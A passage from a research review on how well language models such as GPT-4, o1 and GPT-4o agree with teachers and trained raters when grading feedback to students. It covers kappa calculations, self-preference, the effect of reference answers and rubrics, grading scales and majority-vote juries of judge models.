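Scarlatos and colleagues report kappa for agreement between the human annotators but accuracy for GPT-4, and the two can't be compared directly. However, GPT-4's kappa can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall, which together determine the four cells of the table comparing its judgments with the annotators'. The share of messages that the annotators passed is (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall), and the kappas in the last column are derived from it. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over the two annotators. For the revealing criterion, rounding leaves kappa undetermined. The annotators passed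 at least four-fifths of the messages on that criterion, so GPT-4's high accuracy there is weak evidence of agreement.

GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other on correctness and tone, somewhat better on suggestions, and less well on diagnosis. By the same calculation, GPT-4 judged that 59% of the messages correctly pointed out the student's error, while people judged that 39% did. It passed more than four in ten of the messages that people had failed on this criterion, similar to its rate for completeness in the Dart data. With only 80 messages, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

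The Dart test left open whether GPT-4 was lenient or just tended to answer "yes". A general tendency to answer "yes" would not produce the results here. "Yes" was praise on both diagnosis and tone, yet GPT-4 was generous on diagnosis and harsh on tone, where it called only about 13% of the messages positive, against 35% for people. On correctness, where "yes" was criticism, it passed about as many messages as people did.

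In one printed example of GPT-4's errors, a shop takes 20% off a jacket and a loyalty card takes off a further 10%. The total reduction is 28%, but the student answered 8%, probably by working out 10% of the remaining 80% and stopping there. The feedback told the student that they had added the two discounts together, and GPT-4 wrongly accepted this, although 20 and 10 make 30. Scarlatos and colleagues observe that GPT-4 tends to accept feedback that sounds convincing, mostly when checking it takes a calculation.

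The other question asked for a fraction equal to 3/7. The student chose 9/7, having multiplied only the top by 3. According to the feedback, the student had multiplied both top and bottom by 3 and needed to do so again. Both claims were wrong. GPT-4 still passed the feedback as a good diagnosis, writing that it "correctly identifies" that the student had not multiplied the denominator. GPT-4 had found the real error itself and wrongly attributed that finding to the feedback. In the Dart test, false passes most likely occurred because GPT-4 missed the bug. Here it knew the error and still passed the feedback, so giving a judge the correct diagnosis may not prevent all false passes.

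The third example is a debatable false fail. The student was asked which number divided by 0.5 gives 10, and answered 20 instead of 5. The feedback was that the student had multiplied by 0.5 instead of dividing. GPT-4 rejected this because going from 10 to 20 means multiplying by 2. The feedback is right if the student misread the puzzle as "a number times 0.5 is 10", but it is loosely worded, and a strict teacher might have agreed with GPT-4.

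For the overall score, the correlation between GPT-4 and a human annotator averaged 0.56. Two standard measures of overlap with the teacher's own message reached a correlation of 0.40, even though they gave any teacher's message in the sample a perfect score for matching itself. GPT-4 was therefore the best automatic measure available, and Scarlatos and colleagues then used its scores as a training signal.

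### Grading one's own feedback

On a larger test set, GPT-4 gave its own feedback an average score of 0.94 and the teachers' feedback 0.73. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that the first figure may be inflated, but their agreement study can't test this because none of its 80 messages came from GPT-4. There is some reason to suspect inflation, because they found that GPT-4 tended to avoid mistakes by not clearly naming the student's error, yet as judge it gave its own feedback 0.93 on the diagnostic criterion and the teachers' 0.82. The teachers had also written their messages without knowing the criteria, which put them at a disadvantage, especially on tone and suggestions.

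*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that can detect self-preference. In an introductory Python course at a large American university, students describe in plain English what a few lines of code do. The researchers took 90 answers to 15 such questions. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of the answers, giving 270 pieces. o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, wrote feedback on all 90. Three of the researchers graded the 360 pieces without knowing which came from o1, and then o1 graded them with the same rubric.

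The rubric awards 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria: whether the feedback acknowledges what the student got right, identifies an error, offers guidance, conceals the answer and sounds like conversation. The table gives each quadratic weighted kappa as a range over the three pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Between people | Between a person and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
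| Identification | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Guidance | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Concealment | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Conversationality | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

The kappas for conversationality are low for all raters, human and model, because almost all the feedback earned full marks. Any two raters still gave the same mark more than 90% of the time. On the other criteria, o1's agreement was below the human level, most of all on identifying the student's error.

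The identification result is less serious than it looks. A piece of feedback earned 2 points for naming an important error explicitly, 1 for naming it vaguely or by implication, and 0 for missing it. The judge, o1, was two points apart from a human rater on only 4% to 8% of the pieces, about as often as two people were (6% to 7%). One-point differences were more common with o1, at 35% to 41% compared with 21% to 27% between people. Many of these must be disagreements about whether the feedback named the error explicitly or only implied it, which can be hard to tell apart. For a student who had described some code step by step, feedback that asked for the overall effect "rather than restating it line by line" earned 2 points, while feedback that asked the student to explain the code at a higher level earned 1. Chen and colleagues came to think that the difference between 1 and 2 on this criterion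 mattered little for students.

Because the same raters graded both sources, the design distinguishes self-preference from general leniency, which would raise everyone's marks. Compared with the human raters, o1 gave higher marks to its own feedback and lower marks to the teaching assistants'. The human raters also scored o1's feedback higher, at an average of 8.50 points out of 10 against 7.91 for the assistants', but o1's grading widened the gap. It gave itself too much credit for acknowledgment, identification and concealment, and gave the assistants too little for acknowledgment and guidance.

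Length alone doesn't explain this. Feedback from o1 averaged 61 words and the assistants' averaged 35, but one assistant averaged 65 words and had the best human rating, 9.63. When o1 compared each assistant's feedback with its own, it rated this assistant about the same as another whose human rating was 7.03. Both assistants were human, so self-preference doesn't explain this misjudgment either, and o1 was judging feedback by different criteria from the human raters.

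It is harder to tell whether o1 favoured its own feedback because it had written it, since o1 was the only model among the writers and the only judge in the full comparison. Chen and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If that explains o1's marks, o1 would also favour feedback from many other models, and using another company's model as the judge might not remove the bias. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which at least two models both write and judge feedback.

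Before the main grading, the human raters also trained together in three calibration rounds, each on 20 pieces of feedback, half from assistants and half from o1. They graded separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the rubric. The judge received the finished rubric but none of these discussions. Some of the gap between 0.55 and 0.31 may therefore come from conventions that the raters shared but the rubric left out, such as when a suggestion counts as explicit. The published kappas also cover all 360 pieces, including those from the calibration rounds. If the calculation used marks the raters had agreed on after discussion, the human figures are slightly too high.

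Calibration could produce something that looks like self-preference. Suppose the raters agreed to give little credit for a kind of praise that o1 often writes. A judge without that instruction would seem to favour o1's feedback even if it had no bias towards its own style. Giving the judge the calibration examples and the raters' agreed marks would test this, but nobody did so here.

A small study of essays only partly fits the broader account of self-preference. In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with the official commentary on each. They had models from Google and Meta write feedback on the essays, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model, compared that feedback with the official commentary and chose the better one. Google's Gemma models won at least 92% of the comparisons on specific, actionable advice and on helpfulness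 to the student. OpenAI didn't build Gemma, so narrow self-preference can't be the reason. But Meta's Llama models won only 4% to 14% of the comparisons on relevance to the essay, so o4-mini didn't favour all machine-written text. The official commentary is also written to explain a score, and a careful human judge might well find it less useful for revision. When Jordan and colleagues checked 12 pairs on five criteria, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.578, and o4-mini agreed with their settled labels at 0.139. Sixty decisions are too few to estimate the second figure precisely, but the gap is large.

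A model can also agree with human raters about which system is better overall but match them poorly on individual cases. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators and language models compared an AI mathematics tutor with human tutors from text alone. Both groups preferred the AI tutor on all four measures. However, the models preferred it much more strongly, and their judgments of individual conversations correlated only weakly with the educators'.

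### Essay feedback and judges trained for the task

*FeedEval* examines whether a judge can learn the conventions that trained raters share. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) built a judge for essay feedback and compared it with three teachers who held master's degrees in English education. The judge covers three criteria: specificity (the feedback refers to particular parts of the student's essay), helpfulness (it gives advice the student can act on) and validity (it describes the essay at the level its rubric score implies).

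The teachers saw two pieces of feedback and chose the better one on each criterion. They first practised on two rounds of ten pairs. Their agreement on a further 30 pairs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters), was above 0.85. They then labelled 150 pairs per criterion. GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote all the feedback from prompts that included the essay's score, the rubric or both. These differences between prompts probably made many of the choices easy.

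| Judge | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, about 3 billion parameters, trained for each criterion | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| GPT-5.1, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.751 | 0.615 | 0.682 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.783 | 0.597 | 0.653 |

These figures are accuracies. Measured by kappa, the small trained model scored 0.52, 0.62 and 0.59, well above most of the prompted judges' scores but below the teachers' agreement with one another.

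The two large models did worse than their accuracies suggest. GPT-5.1's accuracy of 0.615 on helpfulness is above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, but below what a judge would get by always giving the same label, which the other published results imply was correct for more than 70% of the pairs. From its accuracy and F1 (which weights precision and recall equally, unlike F0.5), GPT-5.1's kappa works out at about 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.25 on validity. On specificity, its figures are almost exactly those of a judge that always gives the same answer. Chu and colleagues don't report these kappas, and rounding makes them approximate, but no plausible rounding would make them good.

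Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, found much the same with feedback on computer science assignments. Their rubric had 16 criteria covering content, educational value and invented material. On content quality, prompted judges agreed with human experts at chance level, with kappas between −0.019 and 0.077. After training on expert-labelled examples, GPT-4.1 reached 0.686 over the whole rubric.

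The way people grade may explain part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues report that human reviewers tended to grade holistically, so a piece they liked did well on most criteria, while the judge scored each criterion separately. A judge that follows a rubric strictly will then disagree with experts who don't. The best version of GPT-4.1 learned from the experts' scores without seeing their reasons. Its high agreement with them could mean that it learned to recognise good feedback, or that it picked up their habit of letting an overall impression affect every mark.

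The way Chu and colleagues created training data for specificity suggests a different remedy. They asked GPT-4o only to list the passages of the essay that the feedback referred to, without judging quality. A formula then combined the share of feedback sentences that mention the essay with the share of essay sentences that are mentioned. This procedure agreed with the teachers on 89.2% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.72, which was better than any of the trained judges.

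### Why eight tutors and GPT-4o reached 0.775

The most favourable result comes from Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They mainly studied whether a model can extract teaching know-how from tutoring conversations, but because they used GPT-4o to score the results, they also checked its scores against human ratings. Eight mathematics tutors, with an average of 35 months of experience, rated 40 replies to students' mistakes on a scale from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Six tutors rated each reply.

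| | Overall | Usefulness | Caring | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.618 | 0.866 | 0.598 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation with GPT-4o | 0.707 | 0.541 | 0.787 | 0.533 |

A good part of the 0.775 correlation comes from averaging. Cho and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings, averaged over ten runs, with the mean of six tutors' ratings, which is much less noisy than a single tutor's. They report the reliability of that mean (R) as an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for one half of the replies and 0.77 for the other. The usual conversion to a single tutor's reliability, R / (6 − 5R), gives 0.42 and 0.36. Using the averages across the two halves, GPT-4o's expected correlation with a single tutor would be about 0.775 × √(0.39 / 0.79), or 0.54, nearly the same as the 0.56 for GPT-4 against single annotators in mathematics. The estimate is rough,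 but it removes most of the apparent difference between the two studies.

The choice of replies also affects the results, because a wider range of quality raises the correlation between any judge's scores and true quality. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation e and the true quality of the replies has a standard deviation s, that correlation is s / √(s² + e²). It is 0.71 when s equals e and 0.89 when s is twice as large, though the judge is no more accurate. Cho and colleagues deliberately mixed replies by novices, by expert teachers and by GPT-4o under several kinds of guidance, which gave a wide range of quality. Chen and colleagues had a narrower range, since most marks in their sample were 1 or 2 out of 2.

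GPT-4o's ratings of caring correlated at 0.866 with the tutors', but in the mathematics study GPT-4 recognised only 28% of the messages that people called positive. When GPT-4 did call a message positive, people agreed 78% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have ranked messages by warmth reliably but required more warmth than people did before calling one positive. This could explain the contrast, because correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is, while a strict judge scores much lower on a yes-or-no question.

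Rater training has the opposite effect. It makes the judge appear further below the human level, because it raises agreement between people but does not help a judge that was not part of it. Without shared training, the human level can be very low. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study of tutoring dialogues by Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues, in which two annotators' rubric scores correlated at 0.15 and GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.27. GPT-4o exceeded the human benchmark only because that benchmark was close to zero.

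None of this explains why GPT-4o's correlation with the tutors was 0.866 on caring but only 0.618 on usefulness. The same tutors rated the same replies on the same scale, and they were about equally reliable on both criteria (0.81 and 0.78 for caring, 0.82 for usefulness in both halves). No judge can be expected to correlate with these averages at much above 0.9, so GPT-4o was close to the ceiling on caring and well below it on usefulness. Cho and colleagues told the tutors that a useful reply leads the student to recognise and correct the mistake without being told the answer, so a judge has to understand the mistake to assess usefulness.

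This gap also affects how far one can trust the study's main finding, that replies GPT-4o wrote with the right guidance outscored those of expert teachers. A judge that favours model-written text would bias that comparison. Cho and colleagues repeated the scoring with Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, and got much the same result. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's preference for its own text explains the finding, but both models could still favour model-written text. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), on mathematics tutoring with images, two judges from different companies correlated with each other at over 0.98, while the main judge correlated with human experts at 0.725, so close agreement between model judges does not rule out shared errors that people don't make.

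### What the judge can read off the page

The results divide better by how much the judge has to infer than by whether a criterion concerns fact or style. GPT-4o did very well on caring, a matter of style, while the judges did poorly on whether feedback identifies the student's error, a factual criterion that depends on reasoning that isn't in the prompt. Judging whether feedback gives away the answer only requires comparing two texts in the prompt, and o1 had its highest kappas there, 0.53 to 0.63. Correctness in the mathematics study is a partial exception, since GPT-4 agreed with human raters on it as well as they agreed with each other. It had a worked solution to check against, which may have helped.

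Studies in which a model only describes tutoring, without grading it, support this reading.

- In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a model labelled 150 pairs of consecutive exchanges. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.92 to 0.95 for whether the student was confused, 0.87 for whether the student had understood, and 0.65 to 0.67 for follow-up questions and new contexts.
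- In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), a model classified the moves that chemistry tutors made, such as what kind of help they offered, with a mean kappa of 0.79. The researchers had refined the prompt on the same conversations until agreement was high, so the figure would probably fall on new ones.

Marking exam answers against a detailed rubric falls somewhere in between. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers and a Brazilian model called Sabiá each judged the same 200 yes-or-no items. The reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and the model agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. Those scores are higher than most judges achieve on feedback, perhaps because the rubric already breaks a good answer into items to look for. Most of the model's errors were still false passes,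 as in the Dart data.

Teachers find the evaluative questions harder too. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of feedback for learners of English, teachers reached limited agreement on whether a correction was valid, whether the feedback was factually right and whether it explained the error. They agreed little on the other criteria. For the least advanced learners in the study, Krippendorff's alpha on whether feedback was comprehensible was −0.18, worse than chance. A judge model's low agreement score on such a criterion is therefore little evidence of how well the model grades.

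Students are a third group of raters, and when models disagree with them by a wide margin, the models' ratings are almost always higher. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compares the ratings of six models with those of the learners who read the feedback. Counting only pieces that at least two models overrated by more than a point, 92 ratings were too high by that much. Only one rating in the whole study was too low by as much. More than a third of the 92 concerned feedback written to be comprehensive, and the models most often misjudged whether it was easy to understand and whether it showed learners what to review. Models seem to overestimate how much thorough feedback helps learners.

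## Experiments that change the reference answer, the rubric, the prompt or the judge

The studies with teachers and trained raters differ in subject, rubric, sample and judge, so comparing them can't show which of these made a judge agree or disagree with people. Researchers can find out by keeping the texts and human labels fixed and changing one condition of the judging. The biggest gains in agreement have come from giving the judge a correct reference answer, mostly on questions with one right answer. Replacing the judge with a newer model has sometimes made no difference.

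### Telling the judge what the bug is

Koutcheme and colleagues ran such an experiment in their Python follow-up to the Dart test. The programs came from a public benchmark that describes each bug and lists possible fixes. The eight models wrote 456 feedback texts. The six yes-or-no criteria covered whether the explanation of the bug was accurate, selective and clear to a beginner, and whether the suggested fixes were too.

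Each judge graded all the feedback twice, once after describing the bug and the fixes itself and once with the benchmark's description. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge's grades and the human labels. The Llama models come from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini are small models from Mistral AI and Microsoft, respectively.

| Judge | Judge describes the bug itself | Judge receives the true bug and fixes |
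|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The reference did little to improve the two lowest-ranked judges. Phi-3-mini seemed to rely on exact matches with the supplied description, so it was not very useful for judging feedback that made the same point in other words.

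GPT-4o's scores on each criterion show where the reference answer helped. Each is an F0.5 score, calculated separately for the "yes" and "no" labels and then averaged, weighted by how common each label was. The last column gives the score a judge would get by always choosing the more common answer, calculated from the published share of feedback that human annotators passed.

| Criterion | GPT-4o without reference | GPT-4o with reference | Same answer every time |
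|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation accurate | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Explanation selective | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Explanation clear | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fixes accurate | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Fixes selective | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Fixes clear | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The reference improved grading on accuracy and selectivity, which depend on identifying what is wrong with the program. On clarity, GPT-4o did about as well as a baseline that always answers yes, with or without the reference.

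When GPT-4o described a program for itself before grading, it probably found the real bug but listed other issues with it, and could then accept feedback that named only one of those other issues. GPT-4o was also one of the eight feedback writers, and people judged its explanations accurate for 98% of the programs, but only 44% of its explanations were free of non-existent or irrelevant issues. The benchmark's description removed those extra issues. In the Dart test, GPT-4 more likely missed some bugs outright, since many of those programs had several.

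Some of the extra issues were harmless performance tips, such as replacing a loop with a built-in function, which the stronger models often added. The annotators counted these against selectivity because they compared each issue in the feedback with the benchmark's bug and marked the feedback unselective if any issue didn't match, unless the feedback itself called that issue irrelevant. This rule is easy to apply consistently, and the prompt had asked for bugs and fixes, not improvements. But under it a sound tip gets the same mark as an invented fault, which is much worse for a student. A judge with the reference can apply the same matching rule, so part of its gain on selectivity may reflect a shared convention instead of better detection. Jain and colleagues counted harmless tips as valid, and would have labelled some of this feedback the other way.

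GPT-4o (0.60) and Llama (0.65) agreed with the human labels more than the two annotators agreed with each other (0.54). But the annotators' figure comes from the first 88 texts, which they graded from an early description of the criteria before settling their differences. The labels that the judges had to match were presumably more consistent.

A single kappa for six criteria can also make a judge look better than it is. People passed between 76% and 87% of the feedback on the accuracy and clarity criteria, but only about a quarter on selectivity. If all the verdicts are pooled, a judge that always answers yes on accuracy and clarity and no on selectivity reaches a kappa of about 0.55 without reading the feedback. Koutcheme and colleagues do not state how they combined the criteria, so GPT-4o's gains on the separate criteria are better evidence that the reference helped.

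GPT-4o gained most from the reference when it graded its own feedback. Its average F0.5 rose from 0.66 to 0.92 on its own feedback, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 on other models' feedback. Without the reference, it described the bug using the same prompt that had produced its feedback, with settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, so it was checking its feedback against something close to a copy. This can't fully explain the larger gain, because Llama-3.1-70B gained 0.14 both on its own feedback and on other models' feedback.

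### Questions the judge cannot answer

Beginners' programs were fairly easy for GPT-4o, but *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions that the judges often got wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' published set. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked every response as correct or incorrect, with the financial professionals marking the responses to their own questions. A response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

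One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease, and the student must show the effect on the accounts for 2023. The rule is to spread the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A judge without that rule could mistake a fluent answer that reports the $3,000 paid in 2023 for a correct one.

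Because the models served as both candidates and judges, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. In one condition, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, using its own answer as the reference. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. A wrong reference misleads a judge, but agreement also fell sharply on those questions when the judge had no reference. Giving the judge an expert's answer restored much of the agreement. With expert answers, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better than GPT-4o could without them.

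The experiment also shows what makes a reference useful. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa with the experts varied as follows.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by experts | 0.61 |
| The answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

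The margins of error are ±0.06 to ±0.08, so the first two may not really differ. A model can therefore perhaps draft the references if an expert checks them. Checking matters because 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the mathematics and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

An exam question needs only one reference answer, however many students answer it. Grading feedback against a reference takes more work, because the reference has to describe what each student did wrong. In the Dart test, GPT-4 had a correct solution to each exercise, but only the teacher's labels listed the bugs in the 150 programs.

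### When a reference misleads the judge

A reference is also less useful when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the material given to a judge that checked machine-written text for errors. A correct reference helped on single-answer questions, but on news summaries a correct summary alone was no better than no reference (balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565). Giving the judge the article itself improved its precision. Adding the reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judge took differences from the reference for errors.

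If the result carries over to education, it is safer to give the judge a list of the student's actual mistakes than a sample of good feedback. The list resembles the article, because any good feedback has to fit it, while the sample resembles the reference summary, because another teacher could write something quite different and equally good.

*L2-Bench* (2026) is a closer test because it covers language teaching. People scored a model's responses to 48 teaching tasks, and three judge models newer than GPT-4 graded the same responses with three prompts. Judges given the reference answer agreed with the human scores as well as or slightly better than those given a plain prompt. The best combination, DeepSeek V3.2 with the reference, reached a kappa of 0.746. The third prompt, which included the reference and an instruction to reason step by step, gave the worst results. Zheng and colleagues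 found the opposite with GPT-4 on mathematics, where working out the solution first reduced its errors. Teaching tasks rarely have a single solution to work out, however, and the newer judges already had some room to reason before answering. With only 48 tasks, the ranking of the prompts could easily change.

References can also make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about legislation, a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them, which works out at a kappa of about 0.74. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, often because a correct answer was less specific than the official one. On the Dart feedback, GPT-4 instead tended to be too lenient. The human raters in *Beyond Case Law* were two of the researchers, who did not need special legal training because they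 had the official answers and the relevant documents. The result therefore shows how well the judge compares two texts, which is easier than legal judgment.

### Rubrics and grading scales

A rubric defines which qualities count towards a score and how much. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score 96 student essays once with a rubric and once without it. Two English tutors used the same rubric to score the essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. GPT-4.1's total scores agreed with the tutors' at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88 with the rubric and 0.76 without it. Because the study graded essays rather than feedback, the result applies to feedback only by analogy.

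The tutors had used the rubric too. Without it, GPT-4.1 may have applied its own, equally reasonable standards, such as giving more weight to the argument and less to the grammar. The improvement shows that it helps to tell a judge what the experts were looking for, but not that GPT-4.1 read the essays any better.

Even with the rubric, agreement on individual criteria was only 0.53 for content, 0.58 for organisation, 0.66 for vocabulary and 0.73 for language use. Errors on different criteria partly cancel out in the total score. Participants had revised the essays from middling originals, some with AI help and some without, so the essays probably varied a good deal in quality, which also raises agreement.

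Bai and colleagues also ran the same judge and rubric on 640 essays by English learners, already scored by experts. Agreement on the individual criteria was only slightly lower, at 0.52 to 0.66, but agreement on the total was just 0.68. GPT-4.1 graded each essay five times and gave nearly the same total every time (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95), so averaging repeated runs would not remove its disagreements with the experts.

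*GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, uses both a general rubric and rubrics written for single tasks. With the general rubric, the judge scores an answer's treatment of the facts, the articles of law it cites and its analysis. For the task-specific rubrics, legal experts marked the passages of the reference answer that matter for each score, and within them the few words that an answer must contain to count as correct. The judge checks whether the answer covers these passages before it gives its scores. These smaller checks replace much of the judge's overall impression. The procedure of Chu and colleagues is similar, in that GPT-4o only listed the parts of an essay that the feedback mentioned.

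Kumar and colleagues found some support for specific instructions outside education and law. Telling the judge what requirements a text had to meet reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other information did, while the source material helped it find more of the real errors. A detailed rubric may therefore do more to stop a judge from objecting to good work than to help it catch bad work, and catching bad work was GPT-4's main difficulty with feedback.

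Changing the grading scale makes a smaller difference. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 general items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which, unlike ordinary correlation, drops when a judge is consistently too lenient or too strict. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, which agreed most closely with the students, the figures were 0.816, 0.760 and 0.810.

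Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences are but 0.517 for Zheng and colleagues' open-ended questions, for which the 0-to-10 scale gave the highest agreement. Raters could use fractions, so the experiment tested the range of the scale, not the number of available grades.

Li and colleagues didn't include yes-or-no grading, so the best evidence on it is indirect. When o1 graded feedback on code descriptions, most of its disagreements with people about whether the feedback identified the error were by one point out of two. Merging the top two grades would remove many of these disagreements, but it would also hide the difference between feedback that names an error plainly and feedback that hints at it.

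### How newer judges compare with GPT-4

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of judges. Researchers at NVIDIA gave 54 models the same 1,994 answers to grade, each with a correct reference answer. The questions came from six collections covering general reading, technical support and company documents, and none of the collections was specifically on education or law. Three trained annotators also graded every answer as wrong, partly right or right. The table shows each judge's average kappa with the three annotators, for a selection of the models.

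| Judge | Kappa with human annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| *Two human annotators* | *0.801* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-4 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.720 |

GPT-4 (2023) did as well as GPT-5-chat (2025), and Mixtral, an open model from 2024, did better than both. GPT-5-chat also correlated less closely with the annotators than GPT-4.5 did (0.809 compared with 0.874). Being consistently harsher or more generous than people doesn't affect a model's correlation with them, so that alone can't explain GPT-5-chat's low rank.

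Newer models have a much clearer advantage when they must work out the answer themselves. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far higher than GPT-4o on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. A supplied reference removes most of that advantage, because the judge then only has to compare two texts. The Python experiment fits this explanation, since the gaps between Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became very small on most criteria once all three were told what the bug was. Replacing GPT-4 with a current model should therefore help most in settings like the Dart test, where nobody has written down the errors in advance.

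*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested AI assistants that serve groups of people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, judged whether 180 responses met a list of specific criteria. It agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of the judgments, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.8% on average. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because matching a majority is easier than matching a single annotator. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave somewhat lower scores than people did, so it was not lenient like GPT-4, at least on this task.

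### Why a jury of models can do worse than its best member

Some researchers use several judges and take the majority verdict. Koutcheme and colleagues tried this with Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the jury's kappa was 0.06 without the reference answer and 0.26 with it. Llama-3.1-8B alone reached 0.12 and 0.39, but in the jury the two weaker models could outvote it. The result went against earlier work by Verga and colleagues, who recommended juries of smaller models from different companies. Koutcheme and colleagues point out that the jurors in that work were stronger and had worked examples in their prompts.

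When judges are lenient, a majority vote can catch less bad feedback than a single judge. Suppose each of three judges catches 20% of the bad feedback, and their mistakes are independent. The majority rejects bad feedback only if at least two judges reject it, which happens with a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, half the rate of a single judge. If feedback had to satisfy all three judges to pass, the jury would catch about 49%, but it would also reject more good feedback.

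In practice the mistakes are not independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models designed for such verdicts. When the cheaper model wrongly graded an answer to a health question, three language models repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges. Adding one of the cheaper models to the jury as a fourth member never helped significantly.

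On essays by learners of English, the best of the matched judges gave exactly the right mark 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for human raters. Even using a correct judge's mark wherever there was one would have left the group below the human figure. All four judges must therefore have been wrong at the same time on more than 48% of the marks, and no voting rule can correct those.

### Repeating the older studies

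The name GPT-4 covers several dated versions, and OpenAI sometimes retires old ones. Researchers can't repeat the Dart test exactly once the version it used is gone, so they couldn't find out whether letting that judge reason or giving it a list of the bugs would have made it less lenient. Anyone can download and keep Llama-3.1-70B, which did slightly better than GPT-4o in the Python experiment.

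The human labels can be reused to test newer judges. Koutcheme and colleagues published the 456 pieces of feedback with the annotators' labels, so others can run a current model on the same texts and compare its kappa with GPT-4o's 0.34 and 0.60. Han and colleagues released 200 of their samples with all three annotators' grades. A check of this kind is worth running before replacing an old judge with a newer one, since GPT-5-chat was no closer to the annotators than GPT-4 had been.

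## Labelling court opinions: GPT-4 against law students and scholars

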